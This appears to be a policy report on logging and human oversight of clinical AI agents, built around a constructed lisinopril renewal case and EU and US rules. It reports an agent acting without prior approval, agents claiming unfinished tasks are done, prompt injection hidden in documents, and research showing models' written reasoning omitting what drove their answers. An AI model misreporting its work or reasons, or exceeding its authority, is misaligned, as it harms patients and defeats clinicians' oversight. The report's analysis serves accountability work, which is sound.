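| Request and identity | Tue 9 June, 09:14:02. Patient 2207 asks through the portal for lisinopril 20 mg, 90 days. Login confirmed by phone code. Run R-481 | Did the request come from this patient, and which other entries belong to it? |
| Permission | Agent's own account. May read results and renew listed drugs under protocol 3, which Dr Shah signed in January | Who allowed the agent to send this without asking? |
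| Model and prompt version | Model build 5.2.1, prompt version 12 | Did an update introduce the fault, and which other patients did this version handle? |
| Tool call | Search: potassium, serum code only, past 12 months. Response: success, one result | Was the June result missing from the EHR, or did the agent fail to ask for it? |
| Records retrieved | Potassium 4.4, sampled 12 March. Lisinopril, last dispensed 11 March, 90 tablets | How old was the information? |
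| Rule applied | Rule 7: renew if the latest potassium is under 5.5 and less than 12 months old. Result: pass | Was the rule wrong, or did it work on the wrong value? |
| Output shown | To the pharmacist: "AI-generated renewal. Potassium normal." | What could the pharmacist have noticed from the screen? |
| Write to the EHR | 09:14:20. EHR creates order 7731 and confirms it | Did the order exist, and when? |
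| Approval or override | No prior approval. 11:32: pharmacist Lee rejects the order. Reason: "K 5.9 on 7 June, urgent care" | Who stopped the order, and what had she seen that the agent had not? |
| Outcome | 11:33: order cancelled, nothing dispensed. 11:50: Dr Shah phones the patient and stops lisinopril. 10 June: potassium 5.6 | Did he take any more tablets, and did he come to harm? |

The search parameters matter most in this case. With only the retrieved records, an investigator would see a March result and might conclude that the June one had not reached the EHR in time. With the parameters, she can repeat the search without the code restriction, find the June result and check when the EHR filed it. She can then use the version numbers to find every other patient whose renewal used the same search, some of whom may have high potassium that no pharmacist has noticed.

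The outcome entry is easy to leave out because the order never went through, but the patient may have had a few tablets left from March and could still have taken them. Without the record of Dr Shah's call, an investigator could not tell whether anyone had warned him.

The example also shows why a clinic can't judge an agent only by whether its decisions turn out to be right. If the June potassium had been normal, the agent would have made the same faulty search, but the renewal would have been appropriate and the pharmacist would have had no reason to reject it. A reviewer who read the trace could still have found the fault before it affected a patient with high potassium. Similarly, an agent that renews the right drug without authority has still exceeded its permissions, and the next drug it renews this way may be more dangerous.

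### Data retrieved and data that determined the action

Suppose the agent had also fetched the patient's creatinine, his blood pressure readings and two visit notes. The log would then hold the complete execution provenance, which is a full account of what the software did. An investigator could read all of it and still not know why the agent renewed the prescription. To find out, the investigator would need the decision provenance, which is a record of the particular data, rule and authority that led to the renewal.

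In the constructed case, a few lines of ordinary code applied the potassium rule, so the software could record the exact value it compared with the limit. Anyone can rerun the rule with 5.9 and see the check fail. This is good decision provenance, but it did not prevent a bad renewal, because the code applied the rule correctly to the wrong number.

Many agents leave such a decision to the language model, which receives all the data at once and writes "renew". The log then shows that the potassium result was in the prompt, but not whether it affected the decision. To find out, the team can rerun the stored prompt with only the potassium changed, repeating the test several times because outputs vary. If the model renews in 20 of 20 runs at 4.4 and in 2 of 20 at 5.9, the potassium value clearly affects the decision. If it still renews in 19 of 20 runs at 5.9, the model is close to ignoring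 a dangerous result.

This test needs the exact prompt and the same version of the model, which the vendor may since have retired. It measures how the model tends to behave with that prompt, so it can't prove what happened in the original run. A hard limit, such as maximum potassium, is simpler to check in code, with the language model handling the conversation.

### How FHIR divides the work

Clinics do not have to invent a format for these records. FHIR, a widely used standard from the organisation HL7 for exchanging health data, defines record types called resources. The AuditEvent resource records something that happened in a system, such as a search or a login, and the Provenance resource records how a piece of data came to exist.

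When the agent searches for potassium results, the EHR's server can write an AuditEvent with the time, the agent's account, the search parameters and whether the search succeeded. It writes another when the agent creates the order. The agent's software can then attach a Provenance resource to the order, listing the agent as the author, Dr Shah as the person it acted for and the March potassium result as a source.

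The system that answers a request typically creates the AuditEvent, while the application that produces the data typically prepares the Provenance, so an investigator can use one to check the other. If the Provenance for the order lists a creatinine result as a source, but no AuditEvent records the agent fetching one, the investigator has good reason to doubt the Provenance.

Wrongly refusing a renewal can also hurt a patient, but a refusal may leave no Provenance. A Provenance resource must point to the data it describes, and an agent that decides not to renew may create no data to point to. The AuditEvents from its searches would remain, but they would not include the decision.

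Neither resource has a dedicated field for the prompt, the model's raw output, the result of a rule or the screen the pharmacist saw. Developers can put these in general-purpose fields or in a linked document, but two vendors will probably choose different places, and the clinic will struggle to compare their agents. Both resources can point to a description of the software that includes its version. The pointer should name a fixed version of that description, as with MedLog's references to patient data, and FHIR permits this.

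Standard fields also don't show which data determined the decision or how carefully anyone reviewed it. The patient's next potassium result goes into a different resource, and somebody has to link it to the renewal before it can count as an outcome.

### An agent's claim that a task is done

At the end of a run, an agent usually writes a short summary, such as "Renewal sent to the pharmacy and Dr Shah notified." A language model can write this even if one or both of those things didn't happen. The call to the pharmacy system may have failed, or the agent may never have tried to notify the doctor.

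The response to the tool call is better evidence, since it comes from other software, but "success" may mean only that a message joined a queue. To confirm the renewal, the clinic can look for the order in the EHR, then the pharmacy's confirmation of receipt, and then its record of dispensing the tablets. Each comes from a system that the agent does not control. To confirm the notification, the clinic can check whether the message is in Dr Shah's inbox and whether she opened it.

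One of Doctronic's benchmarks in the Utah agreement is the technical completion rate, which counts renewals that reach pharmacy systems. It's a reasonable measure of whether the software works, but it doesn't measure whether the patient collected the tablets or should have been taking them.

The agent's claims about checks need to be verified against the trace, just like its claims about actions. If the agent reports that it found no drug interactions, the trace should contain a call to the interaction checker, with the full medication list in the request and the checker's answer in the response. If there is no such call, the agent did not use the checker. If the list in the request left out a drug, the checker's answer does not rule out interactions with that drug.

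Some facts aren't in any system the clinic can query. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the observation that Doctronic's software, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who asks for more lisinopril. If the patient reports a normal reading, the log should label it as the patient's report so that a later reader doesn't mistake it for a measurement.

### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

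After a patient is injured, a clinic or vendor may have a motive to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a different one. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

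A toy version of this uses three entries from the lisinopril run: the month of the potassium result (3, for March), the rule's result (1, for pass) and the dose (20 mg). The chain starts from 0. Each new fingerprint is the previous one multiplied by 31, plus the new entry, with the total divided by 97 and only the remainder kept.

| Entry | Original value | Fingerprint | Altered value | Fingerprint |
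|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month of potassium result | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Result of the rule | 1 | 94 | 1 | 59 |
| Dose in mg | 20 | 24 | 20 | 6 |

Suppose someone later changes March to May to make the result look more recent. The second and third entries stay the same, but their fingerprints change too, and the chain now ends in 6 instead of 24. Anyone who knows it should end in 24 can tell that somebody altered the log. With only 97 possible fingerprints, a forger could easily find a different set of entries that also ends in 24. Real hash functions have so many possible fingerprints that nobody can do this in practice.

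The person checking needs to know the original final fingerprint, because a forger who controls the whole log can change the month and recalculate all three fingerprints, leaving a chain with no internal contradiction. The software should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the forger's control, such as another department or a regulator. This also exposes the removal of recent entries. If the forger deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and only someone who has the final fingerprint, 24, can tell that an entry is missing.

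A hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent had logged "potassium checked, no recent abnormal result", the chain would have preserved that false statement. It also doesn't reveal an event that the software never logged, because the entries before and after the event link directly to each other. It therefore helps with only one of the five conditions, accuracy, and only against later changes.

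### Why the agent should not keep its own log

An agent that writes its own log can leave out the events that matter most. It may crash before recording the failure that caused the crash. A developer's mistake may affect both the action and its log entry. The agent might also follow instructions that someone hid in a document it reads, and log an ordinary renewal while doing something else. Utah's outside testers reported vulnerabilities to adversarial use of this general kind, though the office's summary does not describe them.

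Logging at a gateway outside the agent, as the MedLog proposal recommends, is safer. The agent's account should have no permission to edit or delete the gateway's entries. The EHR and the pharmacy also keep their own logs, so the clinic can use them to find missing entries. If the EHR holds 412 orders from the agent's account this month and the clinic has complete traces for only 409, staff can look for the three unexplained orders, which a hash chain would not have revealed.

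A gateway records only what passes through it. If the agent applies the potassium rule internally, the log will show the search for potassium and the order that followed, but not the result of the rule. To log that result, the developers have to make the agent send it through the gateway. The entry is worth keeping, but it is the agent's own report, so the log should record where each entry came from to show an investigator which ones have independent support.

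### Why the model's written reasoning is weak evidence

No log can currently provide "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process" for a decision made by a language model, although Doctronic promises this in its proposal, which forms part of the Utah agreement. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a saved copy of this text can't be treated as the explanation of the decision.

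In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They slipped hints into exam-style questions, such as a note that an expert favoured a particular answer. Models often switched to the hinted answer, and in most of those cases their written reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the hint. The researchers knew the hint had made the difference because they could compare the answers with and without it. A clinic that reads the reasoning from a single run cannot make that comparison.

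In other work that year, Anthropic researchers examined a model's internal computation as it added two numbers. The model estimated the sum and computed its last digit along separate paths, then combined the results. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. That is a plausible way to add, but it was not how the model had calculated the sum.

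These experiments used puzzles and sums, and the rate of omissions differs between models, so they don't measure how often a prescribing agent misreports its reasons. They do show that a clear and medically sensible explanation can leave out what drove the output. In the lisinopril case, the saved reasoning might record that the patient's latest potassium was normal. That matches what the model received, but an investigator who read only that reasoning would not learn that the search missed the June result.

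The reasoning text is still worth storing. If the model wrote that the patient had mentioned urgent care and then renewed the drug anyway, the investigator has a lead she might not find elsewhere. She can check whether the patient made that remark in the chat and whether the agent searched for the visit. She can also rerun the prompt without the remark to see if the answer changes.

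## The European Union's AI Act: logging and human oversight as separate duties

Utah set its logging terms in an agreement with one company, while the European Union put comparable duties into a general law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act places its heaviest requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. One article requires these systems to keep automatic logs, and another requires that people be able to oversee them. Neither article requires the logs to show whether anyone actually oversaw the system, and neither applies yet.

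### When a clinical AI system is high-risk

AI can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, when product law requires an independent assessment before sale. For medical devices, organisations called notified bodies carry out these assessments. The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally requires one for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the potassium agent, which proposes a dose for a particular patient, would almost certainly be high-risk. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage of patients and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services.

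Much depends on the maker's declared purpose. Software sold only to schedule appointments or write up visits may not be a medical device at all, and a general chatbot does not become one just because a doctor asks it about a dose. A hospital that builds an agent for its own patients appears to fall outside the first route if it meets the device law's conditions for in-house devices, because those devices do not need assessment by a notified body.

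In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), usually called the Omnibus, amended the Act. Among other changes, it narrowed the term "safety component". The term no longer covers AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation, in ways unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health. This matters for AI built into a device such as a scanner, but not for software that is itself the device.

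### What Article 12 requires of a log

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The log must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here the hospital.

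Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act does not require the log of software that proposes a potassium dose to identify who checked the proposal.

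Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the hospital may control very little of the log. The EHR's record of the creatinine lookup usually comes from software that is not a high-risk AI system, so the six-month minimum does not cover it. An investigator would need both the agent's log and the EHR's record, but the Act does not require anyone to keep them linked.

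### Testing a log of times, users and outputs

Suppose the potassium agent's vendor supplies a log with three fields. For the dangerous order, the log records the time (Thursday 10:42), the doctor's name and the text of the draft. It serves the purposes in Article 12 better than one might expect.

| Purpose | What the log allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spot risks and substantial modifications | Finding every patient for whom the agent drafted the same dose | Which creatinine value the agent used, and which model version was running |
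| Provider's monitoring after sale | Counting drafts by month and noticing that doses have risen | Whether the higher doses were wrong, and why |
| Hospital's monitoring | Seeing who uses the agent and how often | Whether the doctor changed or rejected the draft |

The vendor could argue that every row has something in the middle column, and that Article 12 requires only events "relevant" to each purpose. An assessor could respond that modifications are hard to spot in a log with no version number. The vendor would probably reply that it keeps dated release notes, which can be compared with the times in the log. But those notes will miss a change that the supplier of the underlying model makes without notice. To prevent this, the Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

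The assessor's better argument is that Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, so a system that proposes doses from laboratory results arguably needs a record of those results. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, takes this view and interprets the Article's first purpose for logging as identifying the inputs behind unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further, arguing that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions falls short when people and AI share a task. It proposes also recording each handover of authority, each point where a person was meant to check, and who owned the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's chatbot, so it offers no clinical evidence.

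These are interpretations, and a notified body could accept or reject the three-field log without contradicting the text. A hospital could therefore use a compliant agent and still be unable to reconstruct the potassium decision. Hospitals that want a full trace must require it in the contract. The rules for the second purpose, monitoring after sale, are also looser under the Omnibus, which removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

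### What Article 14 requires of oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, stop the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 also specifically requires that the system enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

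This comes closer than anything in Article 12 to the fourth condition, that the person looking can recognise an error. A doctor who sees "creatinine normal" with no date can't interpret the draft order correctly, so such a screen arguably breaches Article 14 even if the log behind it is perfect. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to assess. A vendor might offer a warning under each draft that AI can make mistakes, but the Act sets no test of whether doctors who see the warning check more carefully.

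The Act also gives the doctor the power to override the system's output but doesn't expressly require a record that she did so. A draft she approved and a draft she rejected look the same in the three-field log. The hospital could therefore show an inspector that its "reject" button works without knowing whether anyone had used it that year.

Separating the two duties causes more trouble as agents become more autonomous. The lisinopril agent in the constructed example took 18 seconds to turn the patient's request into an order in the EHR. A stop button is little help to a clinician who learns of the run afterwards. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so overseeing such an agent consists largely of reading its records and changing or halting it for later patients. A weak log therefore weakens oversight, although the Act assesses the two under different articles.

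Since February 2025, a related duty in Article 4 has required providers and deployers to attend to their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, so they must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### The timetable, and whether medical devices stay in the Act

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The later date will apply to most high-risk clinical AI agents.

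Some systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new units of the same unchanged model. A vendor that launches an agent in July 2028 could in principle keep selling it for years without an Article 12 log. However, vendors often replace the language model inside an agent, and this could well count as a significant change, although the Omnibus does not settle the question. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but it is unclear whether this includes systems sold to public hospitals.

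Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices, but hardly at all to those in Section B. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as part of a revision of the device rules that the European Parliament (2025) summarised as an effort to reduce the burden on manufacturers. According to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a commentary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, Parliament and the member states' governments agreed in May 2026 to leave devices in Section A. The final Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B.

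Observers disagree about how much the move would have mattered. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says developers would have faced the same requirements either way, because the EU would have transferred them into the device rules. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, another law firm's analysis, says that under Section B a requirement applies to devices only when the Commission adopts an act applying it. That looks like the more careful reading. Until the Commission acted, the AI Act would not have required logging for a clinical agent.

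The question is still open. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, calls the revision of the device rules the "critical vehicle" for concerns the Omnibus did not resolve. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that revision on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules, and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was expected to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with the governments.

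The Omnibus itself contains another way to reduce the duties. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the application of parts of the AI Act can be limited. This can be done for Articles 12, 14 and 19 but not for Article 26. A vendor might therefore get relief from the logging requirements in Article 12 while the hospital still had to keep whatever logs the product generated. The current Medical Device Regulation has no explicit counterpart to Article 12, so it is hard to see how the Commission could call its protection equivalent unless the revision adds one.

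### The logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that reached public draft in 2025, is supposed to supply some of the missing detail. Even when finished, it will have legal effect under the Act only after the Commission cites a European version in the Official Journal. Authorities will then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, though following it will remain voluntary.

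The draft covers AI in general and is designed for use alongside a risk management process. It can give vendors a common way to describe events, but the contents of a clinical agent's log will depend on the hazards its maker has thought of. If the potassium agent's risk analysis mentions outdated laboratory results, the vendor has a reason to log the sampling date. Otherwise, the vendor could probably leave the date out and still follow the standard.

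### The logging component of the European Health Data Space

A second law, the 2025 European Health Data Space regulation on the use and exchange of health records, will require EHR systems to include a standard logging component. For each access, the component must record which healthcare provider and which individual saw the data, the categories of data, the date and time, and where the data came from. The requirement is due to apply from March 2029 to systems that handle prescriptions and patient summaries, and from March 2031 to those that handle laboratory results.

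These logs will not depend on the AI vendor, so they will be a useful check on the agent's own report of what it did. Patients will also gain a right to see who has accessed their data. But the component records only the category of data accessed, so the lisinopril run would appear as an access to laboratory results at 09:14, with no sign of the faulty search. The required fields are also designed for human users, so an agent working through Dr Shah's account may appear as Dr Shah.

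### An identity for the agent and a purpose for each access

Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026), in *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, propose a remedy for that last problem. Each time an agent opens a clinical record, the log would show the agent's own non-human identity, a defined purpose and the person or organisation responsible. They would test this in regulatory sandboxes, where AI can be tried under supervision before it goes on the market. Every member state must have a sandbox running by August 2027.

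The article's example is an agent that arranges follow-up care after a hospital stay. It needs appointment schedules, referrals and pending test results. If it opened an unrelated record, the hospital would investigate, as it would if a staff member had looked without good reason. The article is a viewpoint and reports no trial of the idea.

Giving the agent a separate identity takes little effort and seems worthwhile whatever else a hospital does. The recorded purpose is less reliable, because the agent's software will usually supply it and a broad entry like "treatment" would justify almost any access. The proposal is also aimed at agents that read too much, whereas both agents in the constructed cases had good reason to open the laboratory results. A strict limit on access could even add to errors like theirs if it kept an agent from reading about an urgent care visit that turned out to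 matter.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), of the software company JFrog, suggest in *Agentic process evidence* how to make such records hard to skip for agents that write computer code. Their design requires each record to name an accountable owner, though naming human reviewers is optional, and it blocks new code from use if the record is missing or fails verification. The paper does not report the system in operation. A hospital could apply the same rule to an agent's orders, so that the pharmacy received only those with a complete trace. It would need an exception for urgent treatment, since a logging failure should not delay an antibiotic.

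### Six months of logs, and how long harm takes to appear

Keeping logs for six months is long enough to investigate some errors. A wrong potassium dose does its damage within hours or days, so the log will still be there if anyone suspects the agent. But suppose an agent drafts a discharge summary and leaves out the radiologist's advice to rescan a small lung nodule in a year. The hospital could delete the log six months before the scan was due, and the patient might learn of a cancer a year or two after that.

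Legal claims come later still. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It gives an injured person three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Germany, for example, requires doctors to keep patients' records for ten years after treatment ends, but an agent's technical log is not necessarily part of that record.

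| What the law sets a period for | Period |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system (AI Act) | At least 6 months |
| Information for patients on who accessed their data (European Health Data Space) | At least 3 years after each access |
| Patient records in Germany | 10 years after treatment ends |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system (AI Act) | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
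| Product liability claims | Up to 10 years after the product goes on the market, or 25 if the injury is slow to emerge |

An investigator in the nodule case might therefore find the agent's full design documents but no record of what it did with this patient's scan report.

Six months is only the minimum for keeping logs. The period that suits a discharge-summary agent's purpose is surely longer, but the Act gives no method for working it out. Data protection law also limits retention, because hospitals may keep personal data only as long as they need it. A hospital that wants to keep logs for ten years should write down why, and defending possible legal claims is a recognised reason.

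The liability directive gives vendors a mixed incentive. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. That ought to encourage good records, but the duty covers only evidence the company has. A vendor that deleted its logs after six months, as the AI Act appears to allow, may have nothing to disclose. The court could still presume a defect, but the patient would have to persuade it that a defect was likely and that technical complexity made her case excessively difficult to prove.

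## United States rules: access logs and the clinician's ability to review the basis of advice

Unlike Article 12, US federal law does not require clinical AI systems to log their own operation. An older security rule for patient data and an older certification programme for EHR software both require logs, but mainly of who opened or changed what. The law on medical devices instead exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis of the advice for themselves.

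### The HIPAA audit-control rule

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main federal law on the privacy of health information. Its Security Rule applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them, which would include the vendors of most clinical agents. The *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) restates the rule's one-sentence provision on audit controls, 45 CFR 164.312(b), as requiring these organisations to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information.

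D3Rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, a compliance summary, notes that the rule does not specify which events to log or what to retain, so each organisation has to set its own criteria. A neighbouring provision requires organisations to keep their security documentation for six years, but it isn't clear that raw logs count as documentation. The three-line access log from the potassium case would therefore probably comply, despite everything it leaves out.

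Unlike Article 12, HIPAA requires somebody to look at the log. TRICARE's *Audit Controls* (2003), an explainer from the military's health programme, describes the recording duty as the groundwork for a separate duty to review the records. University of Louisville's *TS*, an internal standard, also directs staff to the provision on reviewing system activity, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D). This partly meets the third condition for a useful record, that someone examines it in time. However, the reviewers are usually privacy or security staff looking for snooping and intrusions. In the potassium case, they would see that an authorised agent had opened the patient's chart at the doctor's request, and they would rightly conclude that nobody had breached the patient's privacy.

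In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule, with more specific duties to monitor and record activity. It was meant to protect hospitals from cyberattacks, so even if adopted it would not make an agent's reasoning or inputs easier to reconstruct. The proposal does not seem close to taking effect. In July 2026 WEDI (2026), an industry group for electronic health data, listed the rules HHS was planning, and the only two from the office that enforces HIPAA were on the separate Privacy Rule. HHS could still finalise the proposal, but until it does, the one-sentence provision remains in force.

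### What certified EHR software must log

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to some of their Medicare payments. Ninety-nine percent of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified EHR in 2024, according to survey data cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

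Certified software has to log the date and time, the patient, the user and the type of action, such as viewing, changing, deleting or printing. It must also protect the log against alteration and let staff produce sorted audit reports. These requirements are much more specific than HIPAA's, but the log is still a record of access. The criteria apply to the EHR and not to another company's agent that connects to it. In the lisinopril case, the EHR's log would not need to show the agent's faulty search.

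ONC nearly dropped these requirements. Its December 2025 proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists audit reports among them. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), the proposal covered all 13 privacy and security criteria, and the American Hospital Association objected that removing them could shift risk and cost from developers to providers. HIPAA would still have required hospitals to keep logs, but each hospital would have had to make sure itself that the software it bought could produce them.

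The final rule of October 2026 kept the privacy and security criteria. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC will consider its approach to them in future rules, so it could still change or remove them.

### When decision-support software escapes device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, all of which concern what it is meant to do.

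| Criterion | How the FDA reads it | The potassium agent |
|---|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a monitor or similar system | A single laboratory result is not a signal, but a stream of glucose readings is | Meets it, because it reads finished results |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | This includes test results, discharge summaries and guidelines | Meets it |
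| It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | The professional gets options to consider, and the software does not replace or direct her judgement | Arguable, because it drafts one specific order |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it | She needs the sources, the patient's data and enough time | Depends on what the screen shows |

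The FDA explains its reading of the statute in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The statute is binding, but the guidance is not. The guidance replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington. The FDA issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

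Drafting a single order is a problem under Criterion 3, because the text FDA (2026) reissued places specific treatment directives outside it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids meets Criterion 3 outright. The potassium agent resembles both examples, so its vendor would have a reasonable case that the device rules would not be enforced against it, provided the doctor can review the basis of the draft.

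### What the clinician should be able to see

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy Criterion 4 by describing, in the software or its labelling, the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they developed and tested the algorithm. The description should cover the data they relied on, so that clinicians can judge whether those data represent their patients. Clinicians should also be able to identify and open the sources, such as a guideline with its date or version.

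The output should show the relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The most important information should come first, because a clinician who has to search for it may miss it. A maker can use another approach if it enables independent review, and in some cases the maker may need to test the screen with users.

The examples in the guidance are stricter than the general wording. In one, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It counts as a device because the clinician can't open the full study reports and doesn't learn which studies best match her patient. By contrast, a tool for patients with chronic lung disease passes. It shows the patient's average daily step count, the measurement date and the number of days with missing data.

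By that standard, a draft potassium order with the words "creatinine normal" and no date would be hard to defend. Under the guidance, a recommendation should also rest on inputs that do not omit material information, and a much worse creatinine from the same morning is surely material. But Criterion 4 tests the product's design, so if the agent normally shows the latest result, missing it once would not by itself turn the agent into a device.

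The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It cites automation bias, in which a clinician may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt her, and says this bias increases when a situation needs urgent action. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency mainly under Criterion 3. According to an analysis in National Law Review, the revision moved most of that discussion to Criterion 4 but left at least one reference under Criterion 3.

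This can lead the FDA to treat two similar products differently. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from factors such as blood pressure and smoking history, but it does intend to regulate a version that predicts an event within 24 hours. Alarms for sepsis or stroke also remain devices. The potassium agent is hard to classify because a slightly low potassium level can often wait an hour for treatment, but a very low level with an abnormal heart rhythm needs treatment sooner. A vendor could limit the agent's declared purpose to routine replacement, but the hospital would then have to keep doctors from using it in emergencies.

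### The argument behind the condition

The law does not spell out why a reviewable basis should exempt software from device regulation, but the reasoning seems to be roughly this:

1. The software shows the clinician a basis for its recommendation.
2. That is the real basis, meaning the information and method that produced the recommendation.
3. The clinician has the time and knowledge to judge it.
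4. She does judge it before she acts.
5. So the decision rests on her own judgement, and the patient does not need the protection of device regulation.

All four premises are empirical. Anyone can see whether the screen shows a basis, but checking the other three requires evidence about the model, the clinicians and their working conditions. The conclusion also assumes that a clinician who reviews the basis will catch enough of the errors that FDA review would otherwise have caught. How many is enough is partly a value judgement, since regulation also has drawbacks and can delay useful software.

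The type of software affects whether the basis it displays is the one it actually used. A drug-interaction checker looks up two drugs in a table and shows the entry it found. A language model can cite a protocol that had no influence on the dose it proposes. Tests of whether a cited source supports the advice can't detect this, because the protocol may support the dose anyway.

In its examples, the FDA addresses time and knowledge only by saying that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". If a proper check of a draft order takes two minutes, including opening the chart and comparing dates, a doctor whose agent drafts 40 orders in a shift would need 80 minutes for checking. She is unlikely to have those 80 minutes set aside if the hospital introduced the agent to save time. She may also lack the necessary knowledge. A doctor can understand potassium well and still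 be unable to judge from a description of the test data whether the model works for patients with failing kidneys.

The FDA's guidance assumes that the clinician actually checks the basis of the advice. Of its assumptions, this is the one that good design can do least to guarantee. The CORA experiment, which studied how citations change physicians' decisions, is directly relevant. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, but uses it mainly as a reason to exclude urgent or highly automated uses. For other uses, the guidance comes close to assuming that a clinician who can review the basis of the advice has done so.

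The statute allows this because its test is whether the software is *intended* to enable review. A vendor does not have to show that any doctor has ever opened the link to the protocol. Software that meets the criteria needs no FDA clearance, so the vendor is usually the first to judge whether its own product qualifies.

There is still a good case for the exemption. Without it, a program that finds the right guideline or warns about a well-known drug interaction might have to be regulated as a device, with little benefit. For such programs all four premises are quite plausible, since the basis for their advice is short and a prescriber can check it quickly. The premises become less plausible as the software draws on more data and does more of the reasoning.

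### Why the condition does not fit an agent that acts

When software gives advice, the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation before it takes effect. The lisinopril agent sends the order without prior approval. Dr Shah could review the basis only afterwards, however well the agent recorded it, so this renewal would not rest on her judgement.

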